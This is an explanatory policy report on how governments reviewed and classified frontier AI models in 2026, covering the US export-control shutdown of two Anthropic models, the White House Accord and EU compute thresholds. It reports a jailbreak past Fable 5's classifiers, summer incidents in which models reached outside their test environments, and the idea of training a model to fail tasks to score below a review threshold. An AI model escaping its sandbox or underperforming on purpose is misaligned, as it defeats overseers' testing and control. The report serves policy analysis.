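On August 3, the White House said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, but it would not describe the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

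The White House's testing framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner wrote about it. No news outlet appears to have reported its publication by early December.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said that the framework exempts open-weight models. These models were less capable than the best American closed ones, which may explain the exemption, but they have trailed in hacking ability by only months. If the report is right, the government could review a closed model this year and not review an equally capable open one next year.

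A developer that has not seen the framework cannot find out:

- **The threshold.** The score that makes a model covered is classified, and officials share it only "as appropriate".
- **The test conditions.** These include how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power the testers allow.
- **Later versions.** Extra training can improve a model's hacking skills after a review, but the order does not say when an updated model needs another one.
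- **The timetable.** De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out.
- **The outcome.** The order lists no possible findings, and no duties that follow from them.
- **Appeals.** The order provides no way to challenge a designation, or even a right to written reasons.
- **Access.** There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.
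- **Foreign testing.** Conner raises the possibility that the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, which could affect testing by Britain's AISI.

Companies invited to the briefings may know some of the answers, so they could plan a release around the review while smaller competitors have to guess. Forlini's sources said that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

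### Should the test be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Suppose the NSA announced that a model was covered if it solved 60 of 100 published tasks. A hostile government could use the list as a training plan, because it would show which skills American experts consider most dangerous. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail enough tasks to score below 60. Even an honest developer might accidentally include the tasks in its training data. Tasks based on real operations could also reveal which flaws and methods the NSA knows about.

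These arguments apply mainly to the tasks and less to the threshold. OpenAI has publicly described the hacking ability that makes a model Critical, but has not published every test. The NSA could likewise announce that it covers models able to break into well-defended networks without human guidance. A foreign government would learn little from this that it could not read in a company's framework.

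De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but cites export controls as a precedent for openness. For decades, the US government kept its assessment methods secret but published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations in advance. She proposes that the government similarly publish the level of computing power or capability at which an AI model needs review, and keep the tests themselves classified.

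The analogy is imperfect because anyone can read an encryption product's key length from its design, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. A public screen would therefore flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It would still give developers an early warning, which the present system does not.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure, because a rule about when a 30-day period begins or who hears an appeal gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked why the White House would not release the framework, an official gave no security reason and replied that the fact that it is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to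 "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders knew about the configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy tests and could take it into account. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only a small group of officials could notice, and they would be checking their own work.

De Mooy would require the government to give written reasons for its decisions and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. This would not reveal the tasks used in testing. She would also let a company release its model when the review period ended, unless the government cited a legal power to block the release. This would prevent an endless review, but a company could benefit from cooperating slowly. A fairer rule would start the review period only once the testers had full access.

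### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the test classified but have someone outside the NSA check the results. Under the current order, the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations do research for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed.

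The assessor would examine the model and report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud computing services. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu acknowledges that an extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already do similar work.

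The proposal would make the technical findings more reliable. If an assessor concluded that a model fell short of the threshold and the NSA director classed it as covered anyway, the disagreement would at least be on record. But the centres would be independent of AI companies, not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They would be more likely to notice a badly designed test than to accuse the department of abusing its power. The public would learn more only if the agencies agreed to publish summaries.

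Bearman suggests opening the work to a wider range of qualified testers, because government staff may not keep up with the number of new models. This would add capacity and variety. But private testers often depend on developers for access or income, so the government would need rules to protect their independence.

Congress could change this arrangement by making testing mandatory. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill in the House, would require evaluations of certain models before release. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits and security tests. Mandatory testing would stop developers from opting out of review, but the government could block a release only if the law also gave it that power.

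### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop frontier models, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and ensures that the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work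 and receives the reports.

The accord covers more than the review in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which deals only with hacking ability and with access before release. It also responds to the summer's incidents, in which models from several of the signatories reached outside their test environments. But it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

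The original text had no deadlines. In October, Trump announced a task force to lead the administration's work on AI, run by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on the dates below, which are set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

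| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

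The first deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The January standards are internal, so if one company required its monitors to catch 99% of attempted break-ins and another required 80%, both would meet the deadline. This layer changes little for OpenAI, because its board already has a safety committee.

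The accord also does not say who can stop a release. Suppose that in February 2027, five days before a company plans to launch a new model, an auditor finds that the company's monitors miss a third of simulated break-ins. The board committee is supposed to see that staff fix the problem, but the accord does not require the company to delay the launch until they do. The auditor has no veto. The accord sets no capability threshold above which a company must hold a model back, and no penalty for releasing one too early.

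A company's leaders could still decide to wait, or its board could order them to. If neither did, the government would have to rely on another law, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

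## How did the United States come to block two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. President Trump had signed an executive order ten days earlier, but its review scheme is voluntary, so the department used export law. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

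### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

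The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

Accounts of those calls differ. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials complained about the bypass without explaining why they thought it endangered the country.

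Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21pm. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

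Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Blocking foreign addresses would have let a French student in Boston keep using Fable 5, in breach of the order, and cut off an American on holiday in Rome. The order took effect at once, so the company had no time to build a better check.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used a rule about foreigners to take the model away from everyone. Sacks's account supports this, since he wrote that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, not to screen out foreign users.

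### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks, and on June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved.

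| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | US organisations on the government's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | The approved US organisations, while Anthropic sought agreement to add others |

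Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic made more specific commitments in its own announcement. It promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

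Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing the government, objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

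### The legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreign person.

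The law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
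- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Russian intelligence officer and a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the government some factual basis for its fear, but knows of no precedent for using Section 744.22 to justify a worldwide requirement.

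Section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed it. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He was speaking about "is informed" letters in general, so his testimony did not settle whether section 4817 required more.

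### Is using a model an export?

A bigger legal problem is that Anthropic does not send its models abroad. When a customer in Toronto types a request, Anthropic's computers process it and send back an answer. The model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, stay with Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

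In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export, and so is outside its control, if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers did not think BIS already had that power.

The government could reply in two ways. One is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, extracting some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

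The other reply is that the model's answers are exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. This argument is more persuasive, because a working exploit sent to a user abroad does leave the country. But it only justifies blocking dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. To justify that, he would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers.

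The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. The government's case is stronger here because some employees work directly with the model weights, which are much easier to classify as technology than a chatbot's replies. However, Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

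A court could have resolved some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes legal software, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion employs developers in Canada and had been building Fable 5 into its products. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted AI model. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on the order, so BIS can still try to apply the same legal theory to another company.

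### What the jailbreak showed

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials had reason to take the underlying model, Mythos, seriously. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) cites an official who told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive networks within hours. The official did not say that Mythos had exploited them.

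Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks.

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow. It reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It later added that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

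Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read research on the bypass and also concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work and no dangerous new capability. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Anthropic gave her the research, so although she was an outside reader, she relied on material from one side.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards could keep the public from using the underlying model's ability to find and exploit flaws. They did not dispute how capable that model was. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

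Those safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic sets them to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin. Anthropic thinks Amazon's jailbreak got requests in this group past the classifiers but did not give access to dangerous abilities. Officials thought it showed that people could get past the safeguards within days of the launch.

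Anthropic's tests of weaker models are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers very little help, but they do not rule out a worse one. On that risk, Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. This makes it unlikely that one is easy to find, but Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

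The way the dispute ended also shows that it was about safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. Anthropic announced no reduction in the underlying model's abilities, yet Commerce withdrew the controls. Commerce had allowed Mythos 5 back first, although that model has fewer safeguards, because it trusted the organisations on the list.

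Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order was weak. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The government has not reconciled the two accounts.

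Anthropic warned that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so if the government made every company withdraw a model over one, almost all new releases would stop. An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models on the market were less of a risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability. It is reasonable to require stronger safeguards for more capable models, but the government had not told developers what level of capability required them or how strong they had to be.

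Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given both sides more precise terms for their dispute, though it would not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe.

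### The security experts' letter

On June 14, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 80 signatures that day and 126 by the time SC Media reported on it. The signatories included executives from Sophos, Zoom and Adobe, and a former official responsible for AI at the NSA.

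They argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. Defenders, they said, needed the best available tools to fix software flaws before attackers found them. They also wrote that models of Mythos's class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In this they went further than Anthropic, which claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model.

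Some security specialists objected to the letter. Zack Korman, cofounder of a security startup, thought its statements contradicted each other and noted that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos even if the government gave way. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. The signatories' argument about code review is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on Mythos being ordinary.

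Many people also suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied any connection. The bad relations may explain why the talks failed so quickly, but within two weeks the government had also restricted a model from OpenAI, a company it had no such dispute with.

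### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and had been working with officials on its release since before the Anthropic order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 companies.

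OpenAI described this as a preview for "trusted partners", run at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant, and that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe. The company accepted them as the fastest route to a general launch, but said they should not become "the long-term default".

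OpenAI's own classification did not require such a narrow release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below its Critical cyber threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Techopedia, *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

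A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics from different political camps think the arrangement is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it "de facto involuntary licensing", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "'voluntary' in name only". They argue that after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, no other developer could safely refuse a request.

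Officials' statements make it hard to call the executive order's review voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler, who heads the export control office, BIS, told lawmakers that it has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay out of the review, and that the industry now knows this. An administration official also told Axios that any future model beyond Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

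The administration is right about the law in OpenAI's case. Nobody has produced an order compelling the company to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The company began working with officials before the Anthropic order, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its cooperation. But approval of individual customers came two weeks after that order, and OpenAI said openly that it did not want the approvals to continue long term.

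Anthropic was literally required to have a licence, though only for 18 days. Other developers face something closer to an informal veto than a licensing system, because a licensing system normally has published requirements that an applicant can meet. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that even the administration knows which safeguards would satisfy it.

This veto is limited because export controls apply only to foreign persons, so a company that could verify nationality could continue to serve Americans. A court might also decide that remote access is not an export. But a developer that sued could lose weeks of sales before getting a ruling, so it has a strong reason to cooperate even if it expects to win.

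Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power to block a model. Anthropic supports such a power if Congress creates it through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that the government first produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless it has new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, but Commerce would have had to explain in writing what harm it expected from a jailbreak whose results Anthropic could reproduce with much weaker models.

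## How do the European Union, Britain, China and US states classify models?

The US export order of June 2026 named two models from one company. The European Union, California and New York instead write general rules, so a developer can often work out its legal position before it finishes training a model. Britain tests models but does not classify them in law. China registers AI services that the public uses, but does not grade the underlying models by how much harm they could enable.

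| Jurisdiction | Who classifies | Test | Main consequence | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer notifies the European Commission, which can also designate a model itself | "High impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties to assess and reduce risk and report incidents, with fines or withdrawal for breaches | Rebuttal when it notifies, reassessment of a designation after six months, EU courts |
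| California | The developer, by its own count | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus a revenue test for the strictest duties | Must publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Defends itself in court if the state sues |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer, by its own count | Closely follows California's | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Defends itself in court if the state sues |
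| Britain | Nobody, in law | Tests by agreement with the developer | Advice to the developer and the government | Can decline the tests |
| China | The internet regulator registers public services | Security assessment, mostly of content | No public launch without registration | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in principle |

### The EU's systemic-risk category

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

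The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. How close a model comes to the most advanced ones is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. A model can also stop meeting the definition without changing, because better models have appeared.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which avoids arguing over every model. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

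The company can use the notification to argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, the developer of a large translation model could submit test results showing that the model is far behind the frontier at programming, science and independent work. Evidence that the model refuses to discuss hacking would not be enough. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the category.

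The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, how independently it can work, and how many people and businesses use it. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model that turns out to be excellent at finding zero-days. The model is below the threshold, so the company gets no automatic warning, but the Commission could still put the model in the category.

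A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the European Commission to classify a model by sending a "qualified alert". Under *Recital 113* (Mishcon de Reya's copy), these alerts are meant to make the Commission's AI Office aware of models it may have missed. The new panel first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

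The Commission has been slow to develop this route. It made detailed rules on designation a low priority for 2026, according to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It can still use the criteria in the annex, but a developer with an unusually capable small model has little guidance on how the Commission would weigh them.

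After six months, a developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and judges can cancel or reduce a fine. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category while protecting trade secrets. The US government has not promised to publish a list of its covered frontier models or to allow appeals.

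### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training compute from two numbers that it chooses before training begins:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

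6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations is at 4.5 times the European threshold but less than half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this model alone would not bring the company under California's law.

The formula can overestimate the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having more than a trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. If every parameter worked on every token, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds.

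Liu and colleagues also describe a Tencent model that activates 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters, or about 16%. If Qwen3-Max activated the same share, its estimated training compute would fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A regulator who knows only a model's advertised size could easily misclassify it.

Both laws also count the operations used in later training. A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations in initial training and another 2 × 10²⁴ in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, so it would cross the European threshold during reinforcement learning.

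### Why compute is a poor proxy and getting worse

Developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of training compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of faster AI progress. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take a twenty-seventh as many in 2026, or about 3.7 × 10²³. The 2026 model would be far below the threshold, yet as capable as one the law was written to cover.

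LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies distillation and reinforcement learning as further problems. Distillation can copy much of a large model's skill into a small one at a fraction of the cost. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a particular skill, such as programming, with relatively little extra training.

A model can become more capable without any increase in its training compute. Models that the UK AI Security Institute tested got further into simulated networks when testers let them work for longer. Training data matters too. If two models are each trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one mostly on computer code and the other mostly on novels, perhaps only the first will be any good at hacking.

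The threshold also covers models that pose little extra danger. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. Many would be weaker than models already on sale. Their developers would have to do the paperwork or argue for an exception, and the Commission would have to review their submissions.

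France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to help their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

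Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many ordinary models and save the Commission time, but it would make the law even less likely to cover a small model with a dangerous skill. Lowering the threshold would have the opposite effects. To exempt more ordinary models and also catch more small, dangerous ones, the Commission would have to rely more on capability tests and on its power to designate models.

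Lawmakers keep using compute mainly because they can apply it before a model exists. The model cannot be tested at that stage, but the developer already knows roughly how much computing power it has reserved. Compute is also hard to dispute, and a model cannot hide it by deliberately underperforming on tests. Students and small firms can see at once that the strictest rules do not apply to them.

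Compute is also still some guide to ability, since Bengio and colleagues find that using more of it for initial training continues to improve models. It is therefore a reasonable proxy for choosing which developers a regulator should question, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. The Commission's research service, the JRC, has looked for something better, and coordinated six expert reports that cover compute thresholds and ways to categorise models (JRC, 2025).

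### What the Code of Practice asks

The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law describes these duties briefly and in general terms, so the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the law.

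*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter makes the Code similar to the companies' own frameworks. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that a signatory must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market. The signatory may release the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable and will remain so.

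The company makes that judgement itself, so two developers with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code. The company does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission could disagree afterwards and demand changes.

The Code also requires each company to say who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. Companies must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, so an official who has to sign off on a model must be able to get the computing power to test it. This requirement goes further than some company policies, which name a decision-maker but promise no resources.

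### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and these powers as a fallback.

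Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

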